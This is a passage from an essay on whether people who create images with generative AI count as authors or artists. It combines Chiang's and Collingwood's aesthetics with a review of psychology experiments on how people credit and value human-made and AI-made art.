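Some choices also affect a work more than others. A writer who decides to tell a story from an eight-year-old's point of view settles much of its vocabulary. A photographer who takes two steps to the left moves everything in the picture. Chiang counts photography as an art because people gradually discovered how many choices a camera offers. He gives image models less credit partly because he compares all the decisions that go into a painting with a single prompt of a few hundred words. Users who revise a prompt for weeks make many more decisions than that, though some of their revisions may have no effect.

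People can also express something by choosing what to put together and how to present it. Cross's *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* describes Sofia Crespo's *Critically Extant* (2022), a series of pictures of endangered or extinct species that she made with an image generator. One is the Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey. Its picture does not look like a fish, because there are almost no images of the species in ordinary online spaces. By itself it is a failed picture of a gudgeon, but as part of a series about threatened animals it shows how little attention people have paid to them.

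Crespo needed few words for the series, and most of its meaning comes from her choice of animals. Chiang complains that a model fills gaps with whatever is common online, and Crespo made that tendency her subject. Her method is limited because viewers must know how she made the pictures, and because a later model that drew the gudgeon correctly would be useless for her purpose.

### Words that nobody means

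Chiang also argues that language requires an intention to communicate. ChatGPT can produce the words "I am happy to see you", but he says it feels and wants nothing, so it is not communicating anything. A dog can communicate that it is happy to see you without words. He compares a model's sentences to the dark spots on some butterflies' wings, which birds mistake for a predator's eyes.

In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about creativity. She argues that following rules does not prevent creativity, since artists without AI have also worked within rules, but that creativity requires agency. In her view, the rules behind generative AI only model certain functions of agency and cannot give it actual agency.

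This counts against crediting the model, but it doesn't show that the user has nothing to express. Chiang himself writes that a sincere "I'm sorry" is valuable however many people have said it before. The speaker makes hardly any choices, so sincerity doesn't depend on making many choices. Chiang also mentions people who send printed greeting cards. Everyone knows they didn't write the verse, but they can still mean what it says. They would feel dishonest only if they copied it out and passed it off as theirs.

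A person can mean something by words she did not compose, but that doesn't make her their author. Chiang illustrates this with a kiosk where a customer types in an idea for a book, and a hidden librarian finds the closest match and changes the names. He told Erickson that the customer would be a plagiarist, even if the old book was out of copyright and she had no idea how the kiosk worked. The example is convincing for a kiosk that returns an existing book, but less so for a model whose output matches no particular book, because then there is no other author whose work she has taken, although she still has not written the book herself.

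### Collingwood on craft and art

The British philosopher R. G. Collingwood gives a better reason to think small choices matter than how many of them there are. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), he distinguishes art from craft. A joiner knows the measurements of a table before he makes it, and chooses his wood and tools to carry out that plan. A poet making up verses on a walk has no such plan, and a sculptor playing with clay may find it turning into a little dancing man under his fingers.

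Collingwood suspected that the greatest works of art always contain some planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collingwood’s Aesthetics* explains that he accepted that an opera needs a great deal of technique but denied that technique makes it art.

R. G. Collingwood thought that artists don't know exactly what emotions they are expressing until they have expressed them. At first a person notices only some disturbance and can say no more than "I feel … I don't know what I feel". She finds out what it is by expressing it. He has a painter explain that "one paints a thing in order to see it", and that she sees far more in her subject as the work progresses. Someone who only looks at the subject gets less out of it because she puts less in. If he is right, a person who leaves the small choices to a program may get a good picture, but she misses much of the process that could have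 shown her what she wanted to express.

Collingwood also contrasts expression with description. He says a writer who wants to express terror should avoid the word "dreadful", because it only names a kind of feeling, while the terror she feels is not quite like any other. An artist, he says, wants "a certain thing", not a thing of a certain kind. People who write prompts usually ask for a kind of thing, and countless pictures would satisfy a request for a melancholy harbour at dusk. This objection to prompting is weaker if the user leaves out "melancholy", describes the boats and the light, and judges for herself whether each result has the feeling she is after.

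Chiang would not want everything in Collingwood's theory. Collingwood held that the real work of art exists in the mind, and that the painted canvas helps other people to reconstruct it. One objection, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that two viewers who found different things in a painting would then be talking about different objects and could not disagree. Collins writes in *Romantic and Post-Romantic Notions of Artistic Expression* that theories defining art as expression have largely fallen out of favour. But Collingwood's description of how some artists work could be right even if his definition of art is wrong.

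### Whether repeated prompting is discovery or recognition

Suppose a woman wants a picture of her late grandmother's kitchen. She types a description, and the result feels wrong. She asks for less light, but it still feels wrong. Then she notices that the table is too tidy, asks for a half-eaten breakfast, and realises she is still struck by how suddenly everything stopped. She now understands her own feeling better and has changed the picture because of it, which seems very close to what Collingwood described.

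A man types the same first description, gets forty images of kitchens and keeps the prettiest. He has recognised something that pleases him, but he would have accepted any other image that was just as pretty, whereas Collingwood's artist will not accept a substitute.

Many users are somewhere between these two. Someone may look at a picture she never planned and feel that it is exactly right. She may still be expressing herself despite her surprise, since Collingwood's poet also finds a line in his head before he decides whether to keep it. Collingwood even says that a reader who understands a poem expresses his own emotions in the poet's words. The poet differs from the reader in having worked out how to express them.

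The user who finds the right picture among forty pictures of kitchens may therefore be expressing something, but in the way a reader does. Her position is stranger than a reader's because no poet has solved the problem of expression for her. Collingwood would probably have denied that the picture expressed anything before she found it. He made fun of people who thought that a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random could eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, and he refused to identify those works with a series of letters.

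Chiang's point about controls helps separate these cases. If the woman sees that a cup should stand nearer the edge of the table, and the program moves only the cup, her discovery goes into the picture. If the program draws a whole new kitchen, she has still learned something about what she wants, but she has to hope the next picture shows it.

### Tools, media and collaborators

The computer scientist Aaron Hertzmann wrote in 2018 that "Computers do not create art, people using computers create art", which Young and Terrone quote as a clear statement of the view that a model is a tool. On this view, an artist needs a purpose and the ability to use the tool for it. *An Agent or a Tool?* (Holtgrave, 2025) similarly argues that people still do the same things as before by different means, and that they treat AI as an agent because they lack practical knowledge. Lack of knowledge may explain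 why beginners treat it this way, but because of the random seed even an expert cannot predict details the prompt leaves out, such as which way a pear will lean.

Young and Terrone see Midjourney as a medium rather than a tool. They point out that people think an ordinary tool is broken when it becomes unpredictable, whereas Midjourney is unpredictable even when it works properly. Artists in any medium have to deal with resistance from their materials. A garden, unlike a marble sculpture, keeps growing after the artist has worked on it. Weak control is enough for an artist using a model, provided it lets them leave a personal mark on the result.

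They add that a painter can choose to be unpredictable, as Pollock did, but that a user of generative AI has no choice about this. They wrote that nobody could ask Midjourney for a sunflower filling exactly one third of the picture. People can now give some programs a sketch showing where the sunflower should go, so the contrast with painters is weaker than it was.

Anscomb sets a stricter standard, under which an artistically creative person must know how to produce a valuable result and be able to judge the work along the way, which requires intentions. The program AICAN doesn't meet this standard because its developers supplied the reasons for avoiding familiar styles, and it has none of its own. Ahmed Elgammal, who led the project, nevertheless gave the program sole credit when he exhibited its pictures.

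Anscomb denies that a program deserves sole credit for producing a picture, but thinks it may deserve some because it determines visible features and doesn't do so at random. She can call it an agent because she uses the AI philosopher Margaret Boden's definition, under which an AI agent is just a self-contained procedure. How much credit the program deserves depends on what makes art valuable. Its share is large if only the look of a picture matters, but may be smaller if other kinds of value count too.

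Young and Terrone reply that when someone photographs wine splashing into a glass, nobody credits the wine, even though no one controls the ripples. Anscomb could object that wine does not follow a procedure, but Young and Terrone answer that an agent without intentions still cannot co-author anything with a person who has them. I think they are right about co-authorship, though viewers may still want to know which features came from the program.

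Crediting a program can also draw attention away from people. In 2018 Christie's sold *Portrait of Edmond Belamy* for $432,000 as a work "created by an algorithm". A group called Obvious had made it with a network trained on 15,000 portraits. Anscomb notes that Robbie Barrat, the developer behind the network, received neither credit nor payment.

Some practitioners still prefer to speak of AI as a partner. *Rigorous creativity* (Manghani and Savage, 2025), which draws on a year-long programme at Tate Britain, describes AI as "an encounter" and a partner rather than merely a tool. This may be a fair description of working with something that keeps surprising you, but it doesn't show that the program is trying to achieve anything. Collingwood called every performer a co-author because a score leaves countless points for the performer to decide, but he expected performers to cooperate intelligently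 with the composer.

Cross thinks people who argue over tools and collaborators usually assume the finished picture is the work of art. He suggests that some artists are exploring how a model represents the world, and that their pictures are records of this. He compares it with Marina Abramović's *Rhythm 0* (1974), in which she put 72 objects on a table and let the audience use them on her for six hours. She set the conditions but could not predict what the audience would do.

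On this account an artist needs less control over the pictures, but she must make the exploration mean something, which separates her from a content moderator who tests the same model for safety. Mario Klingemann, for example, wrote his own program for *Memories of Passersby I* (2018) and trained it on thousands of portraits from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries. Its invented faces show viewers the conventions of portrait painting. Chiang allows for something similar in writing. In an interview with the Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), he said that using language models to write about language models might open some possibilities, but he expected it to remain a niche, like art made with digital scanners.

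Cross's account suits Crespo and Klingemann better than Jason Allen, who wanted people to admire the picture itself and kept his prompts secret.

### Bennett Miller's hundred thousand images

Chiang's own example of the film director Bennett Miller is a good test of his argument, because Miller's work seems to count against the essay's title. Chiang says Miller wrote detailed prompts for DALL-E 2 and had the program revise and manipulate the images repeatedly. He generated more than a hundred thousand images and exhibited twenty at the Gagosian gallery.

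If Miller decided whether to keep, change or drop each image, he made over a hundred thousand decisions. That is ten times as many as the writer in Chiang's short-story example, and about five thousand for every picture he showed. By count alone he would easily qualify as an artist, but Wong is right that such numbers cannot settle the matter, even when they favour the person using AI. Rejecting a picture may take only a glance, and visitors cannot see the rejected ones, whereas readers can see every word a novelist chooses.

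Miller has said he could not get comparable results from later versions of DALL-E. Chiang compares him to someone who hacked Microsoft Paint to behave like Photoshop, then found that the hack no longer worked in a new version. Young and Terrone could say that Miller had learned to work with a particular material. A less flattering explanation is that DALL-E 2 supplied much of what made the pictures striking. A painter who can no longer buy her favourite paint loses the surface it gave her work, but she can still make the same composition with another brand. It would help to know how much of his compositions Miller could recreate with another program.

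Collingwood's theory is a reason to look at how one image led to the next. Miller's repeated revisions suggest that he was responding to what he saw, and months of this could have taught him what he was looking for. The best evidence would be a full record of what he changed at each stage of one exhibited picture, and why. If the changes moved steadily towards something that the early versions only hinted at, he was probably discovering what he wanted to express. If he jumped between unrelated images until one impressed him, he was choosing as a collector does, although he could still have expressed something by exhibiting those particular twenty.

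## Experiments on whom people credit for handmade and generated art

Bennett Miller exhibited twenty pictures chosen from thousands, and some visitors might have judged them differently if they had known how he made them. Psychologists test such reactions by presenting the same work with different accounts of how it was made. Participants may be judging how good the work is, who made it, or who should own it, and an answer to one question is weak evidence about the others.

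### Time, copies and the artist's hand

In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and his colleagues gave people a poem and told half of them that the poet had spent four hours on it, and the other half eighteen. As Big Think recounts, the second group rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it. The team found the same with a painting. Psychologists call this use of effort as a clue to quality the effort heuristic.

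Whether people take long work as a sign of quality depends on what they believe about art. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from long work. The heuristic also doesn't help people judge authorship, since the poet wrote the poem whether it took four hours or eighteen. Knowing that Jason Allen spent 114 hours on his picture might make some viewers think better of it without making them any surer that it is his.

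Newman and Bloom (2012), in *Art and authenticity*, asked why people value an original above an identical duplicate. Jarrett (2012), in *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork*, describes two of their five experiments. In one, 180 people put a value on two similar paintings of a covered bridge. Those who read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence tended to value the paintings about equally. Those who read that one artist had copied the other valued the copy much less. The law also distinguishes copying from coincidence, and protects two identical poems if the poets had never read each other.

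In another experiment, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more if the sculptor had worked on it by hand than if he had relied on machinery, but the method mattered far less for the furniture. Effort cannot be the whole explanation, because Newman (2013) reports in *The duality of art* that the difference appeared even when the total effort was the same. He also reports that people valued an authorised reproduction by the artist's assistant much less than one by the artist himself. He suggests that people believe in contagion, the idea that an object takes on something of a person who touches it. This belief would also explain why many people refuse to wear a sweater that Hitler had touched.

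Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith tested the assistant's role more directly in *Are artworks more like people than artifacts?* (2014). Participants read about a painting called *Dawn*, which either the artist or an assistant following his instructions had painted. Only a duplicate survived, and participants rated from 0 to 100 whether the duplicate was still *Dawn*. Labroots (2014) reports that people were more likely to say it was not *Dawn* if the artist had painted the original himself. The researchers also varied other details, such as whether the artist thought well of the picture, but his physical involvement had the most influence. One participant, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy*, reasoned that a copy of an assistant's painting had not lost the artist's hand, because the artist had not painted the original either.

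Nobody asked these participants whether the assistant was the author. A collector could pay less for a wax sculpture of the pope because Daniel Druet modelled it, yet still consider Maurizio Cattelan its author. Rubens charged less for pictures his pupils had begun, but he did not suggest that the pupils were the authors.

Touch may also matter because it usually comes with control. In *The Mind in the Object*, Kreuzbauer, King and Basu argue that people prefer handmade things because making them combines forming an expression with giving it material shape. If so, a picture that someone shaped closely through software might keep some of the value of handwork. That value would be harder to explain by contagion.

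### An AI system as a tool or as an artist

*Portrait of Edmond Belamy* was sold as the work of an algorithm. This led Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) to ask, in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, whether describing art this way changes how people assign responsibility for it. They wrote a story with four human roles: a technologist who creates the learning algorithm, a crowd that produces the pictures it learns from, an artist who uses both to train a system, and a curator who chooses the final picture and takes it to auction.

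In their main experiment, about 320 people read one of two versions. One described the AI as a tool in the artist's hands and the other as an artist that acted for itself. People who read about an AI artist gave more responsibility to the AI and the technologist, and less to the human artist. They also divided up $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans, and moved money from the artist to the technologist. If the two groups were equal in size, the paper's test statistics imply shifts of about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations in responsibility and 0.5 to 0.6 in money. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.)

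The AI in the second version also did more by itself, so the wording alone may not explain why readers gave the artist less credit. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the AI's behaviour from that of the words describing it. If readers believed that the artist had done less, they were right to give him less credit. In both versions they ranked the artist first, then the curator, the technologist and the crowd. Choosing the final picture therefore earned credit, though less than training the system that made it.

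The "artist" in this story trained a model, which most people who write prompts have not done. The study also measured responsibility and money rather than authorship. A gallery owner, for example, might be responsible for a picture that breaks the law without having authored any of it.

### Who the public thinks should own a generated picture

In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) asked about authorship and ownership separately. They recruited 432 people in the United States for an online exhibition with $25 prizes for the ten best pictures. Ninety-five "creators" made a picture with DALL-E 3 and judged it. Another 169 people made a picture, judged it, and then judged four of the creators' pictures. The remaining 168 only judged other people's pictures. Those judging others' work could see every prompt and rejected image.

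On average, participants leaned towards agreeing that creators had used creativity and effort, but were neutral about skill. They gave these answers about authors and owners:

| Candidate | Agreement that they are an author (−3 to 3) | Share giving them commercial rights |
|---|---|---|
| The user | 0.51 | over 60% |
| Artists whose work trained the model | 0.58 | about 50% |
| The AI model | 0.03 | about 19% |
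| The company that developed it | −0.48 | about 33% |

Participants could choose several answers, and many did. The last two rows show that people were more willing to call the model an author than to call the company one, but more willing to give rights to the company. Authorship and rights therefore need to be treated as separate questions. Participants may have thought that a program cannot use money, or that a business deserves a return on its investment. These are views about ownership, and neither implies that the company made the picture.

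Agreement that prompters are authors was also weak. The average response was 0.51, about halfway between "neither agree nor disagree" and the mildest form of agreement, and responses varied widely. It would be misleading to report that the public regards prompters as authors.

Lima and colleagues expected self-interest to make people favor themselves, and it did when they scored the pictures. Creators rated their own pictures 1.7 to 2.0 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 10, than others did, and those scores decided who won the prizes. But creators rated their own authorship 0.85 points lower, or about half a standard deviation, than judges who had also made pictures rated it. Those judges also gave themselves less authorship than they gave other people. Creators were no more likely than anyone else to say that users should hold the rights.

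The researchers suggest that creators may have been wary of authorship because it can bring liability. Another possible explanation is that creators know how much of the picture they had not imagined beforehand, while judges who read the prompt and see the result may assume the creators intended all of it. The study did not test the second explanation, and most creators had little chance to develop a plan. Half of those who entered a picture made no more than two, and they took about six minutes on average.

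People who make things with AI also distinguish being the author from feeling that the result is theirs. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) reviews research in which people claimed authorship of generated text without feeling that it was their own. Greater influence over the text increased the feeling of ownership, but personalisation alone did not. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a study of about eight people, half felt strong ownership of what they had made with an image system that let them adjust its assumptions first. One of them said that authorship did not change, because "I am still the author regardless". Some of those who felt little ownership said they had started without a definite idea, and others felt that the program's multiple-choice questions had steered them. These explanations are close to the question of who conceived the work, but the study is too small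 to show how common they are.

### The same picture with a different label

Many experiments compare how people react to pictures labelled as human-made or AI-made. In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned these labels to paintings that were all made by AI. People rated the paintings labelled as human-made higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. A second study repeated the result and suggested that perceived effort and whether a painting seemed to tell a story partly explained it.

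*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (Horton, White and Iyengar, 2023) reports a similar penalty across six experiments with 2,965 people. It persisted when participants said they could not tell the AI work from human work, and when they believed a person and an AI had made it together. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, an account of the same research, adds that people saw the human partner as more of a creative force if they had first considered AI art made without human help. So the credit a person gets for the same contribution to a joint work depends partly on what viewers compare the work with.

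The size of the penalty varies widely. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Will people embrace AI art?*, had 60 students in Shanghai rate 80 generated paintings, half of them labelled with invented human names. They report differences of 0.63 standard deviations for creativity and 0.92 for aesthetic value, which are large for this kind of research. Dividing instead by the variation in each student's preference for the human label reduces these figures to about 0.44 and 0.65.

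The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) pools results from many studies, which gives a better idea of the usual size of the bias. It found a small bias against AI art in how people perceived a work's visual qualities and felt about it, and a moderate one in the meaning they found in it, including the creativity they attributed to it. The bias was weaker among younger people. *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* (Dolan, 2026) reports that it was stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries.

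De Rooij told Dolan that many of the studies describe AI as an artist working alone, which is not how most artists use it. This limits what the studies can show about people who make art by prompting. A participant who reads "Created by AI" is told that no person made the picture, and if she then finds less intention in it, she is only believing the label. Someone who spent weeks revising the picture would therefore object to the label rather than to her reaction.

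*Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) used a rating scale with 250 people and a choice between two pictures with 102 others. The two methods gave conflicting results, and the researchers concluded that rating scales may miss a preference for human art that people show when they have to choose.

### Who had the idea and who designed the layout

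Few experiments divide the work between a person and a machine finely enough to show which part matters. *Co-creating art with generative artificial intelligence* (Messer, 2024) did so with 278 people, who all saw the same landscape. They were all told that the artist had painted it herself in oils. The accounts varied in whether she came up with the idea herself or by brainstorming with a chatbot, and whether she imagined the layout herself or arranged it from compositions provided by an AI tool.

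Whether the artist had designed the layout herself or used an AI tool affected how much people liked the painting and how far they considered it art. The source of the idea made no significant difference to either. On a ten-point scale of how much the painting belonged to the category of art, people gave it an average of 8.1 when the artist had designed the layout and 6.3 when she had used the tool. They admired the artist less if she had used AI for either the idea or the layout, although they thought her slightly more creative.

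This result is closer to copyright's distinction between ideas and expression than one might expect from people with no reason to think about copyright. The artist held the brush throughout, so the result also shows that people's judgments depend on more than handwork. A layout is partly conception and partly execution, so the result doesn't show that either matters more. It suggests that people care who decided the particular form of a picture. But Messer asked about art, liking and admiration, so we can't tell whether anyone thought the artist had stopped being the author.

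A further experiment with 116 people compared an artist who only prompted an off-the-shelf generator with one who had trained the AI on a chosen set of his own paintings. People gave the second artist's work more recognition and were more willing to call it art. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing the effect of control, but training a model on one's own paintings also takes effort and makes the result more personal, and any of these three factors could have impressed people.

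Zhang and colleagues tried to vary only effort. They told 60 students about "SuperPainter", an imaginary AI that had cost 500 million yuan to develop and took 30 to 40 minutes over each picture, and asked them to compare its work with that of ordinary AI and human artists. Ratings were more favourable where the students perceived more effort. All the extra effort came from a machine and its developers, so people can value effort in a picture without thinking that the person who requested it did anything more.

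### When people infer the maker from the picture

Outside experiments, pictures often have no reliable label, so people guess whether a person or an AI made them. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of pictures, one by a human and one from DALL-E 2. People tended to prefer the generated picture, and a separate group identified it more often than chance. So the penalty in the label studies is not evidence that generated pictures look worse.

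Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed a much larger test that a blogger posted in 2024. More than 11,000 readers judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-made, and were asked to name a favourite. The typical reader got 60 per cent right. Readers were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made when it was their favourite, after adjusting for differences between readers and between pictures. This held for both AI-made and human-made favourites. In every group, including those most hostile to AI art, between a third and two fifths of readers chose an AI-made favourite and believed a person had made it.

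The blogger's test doesn't show whether readers liked pictures more because they thought a person had made them, or thought a person had made them because the pictures seemed so good. Chen and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale was associated with an 11.5-percentage-point rise in the chance of guessing "human". Because the ratings came first, this result fits the second explanation, but it doesn't prove it, since something else about a poem could have raised both its rating and the chance of that guess.

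If people do reason this way, Allen's appeal to his state fair prize is more persuasive than it should be. A judge impressed by the picture may feel that somebody must have meant it to look like that, but this feeling was regularly wrong in the blogger's test.

### Ordinary ideas of authorship and the rules that need them

These experiments are evidence of how people use the word "author", which does not seem to be how lawyers use it. Lima's participants were willing to assign degrees of authorship to users and to thousands of unnamed artists. Copyright law allows joint authors, but each person either qualifies as an author or does not. A theory that gave one person all the credit for a generated picture would therefore need to explain why so many people want to divide that credit.

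The law should also take some account of public opinion. Lima and colleagues argue that people are more willing to obey laws that match their intuitions, and that copyright can only encourage people to create if they understand what it offers them. These are good reasons for legislators to commission surveys, but weaker reasons for judges to follow them. The judges in Thaler's case asked what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, and answers from internet users in the 2020s are poor evidence of that.

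Legislators would also have to weigh things that the participants did not. About half of the participants would give commercial rights to the artists whose work trained the model, but they did not have to say how anyone would find those artists or whether each artist could forbid the user to sell a print. Some might have preferred to pay the artists if the survey had offered that option. A preference for rewarding effort would not restore the "sweat of the brow" doctrine, which the US Supreme Court rejected on constitutional grounds.

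A different difficulty for theories of art is that people's reactions mix good reasons with doubtful ones. It is reasonable to value a painting less on learning that its painter copied the scene, because she achieved less. It is much harder to say why an artist's touch should improve a bronze if he would have decided every detail either way. An experiment can measure both reactions but cannot show which is justified. Philosophers who think that only the look of a picture matters have to explain why so many people disagree, but they could answer that those people are mistaken. Similarly, a poll showing that most visitors dislike *Fountain* would not refute Danto. Epstein and colleagues offer their own results as a report of what people think, not of who should be held accountable.

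A more useful experiment for the dispute over prompts would show everyone the same picture and vary only the description of how it was made. Some participants would read that the user had typed one prompt, others that she had made 624 unconnected attempts, and others that each of her 624 requests had changed one thing and kept the rest. They would then judge separately how good the picture is, how far she is its author and whether she should be able to stop people from copying it. Lima's team recorded how many images each creator made, but let the creators choose the number. If people gave equal credit for connected and unconnected attempts, they would probably be rewarding persistence. If they gave more credit for connected attempts, their idea of an author would be close to the one behind the U.S. Copyright Office's objection to Allen's prompts.
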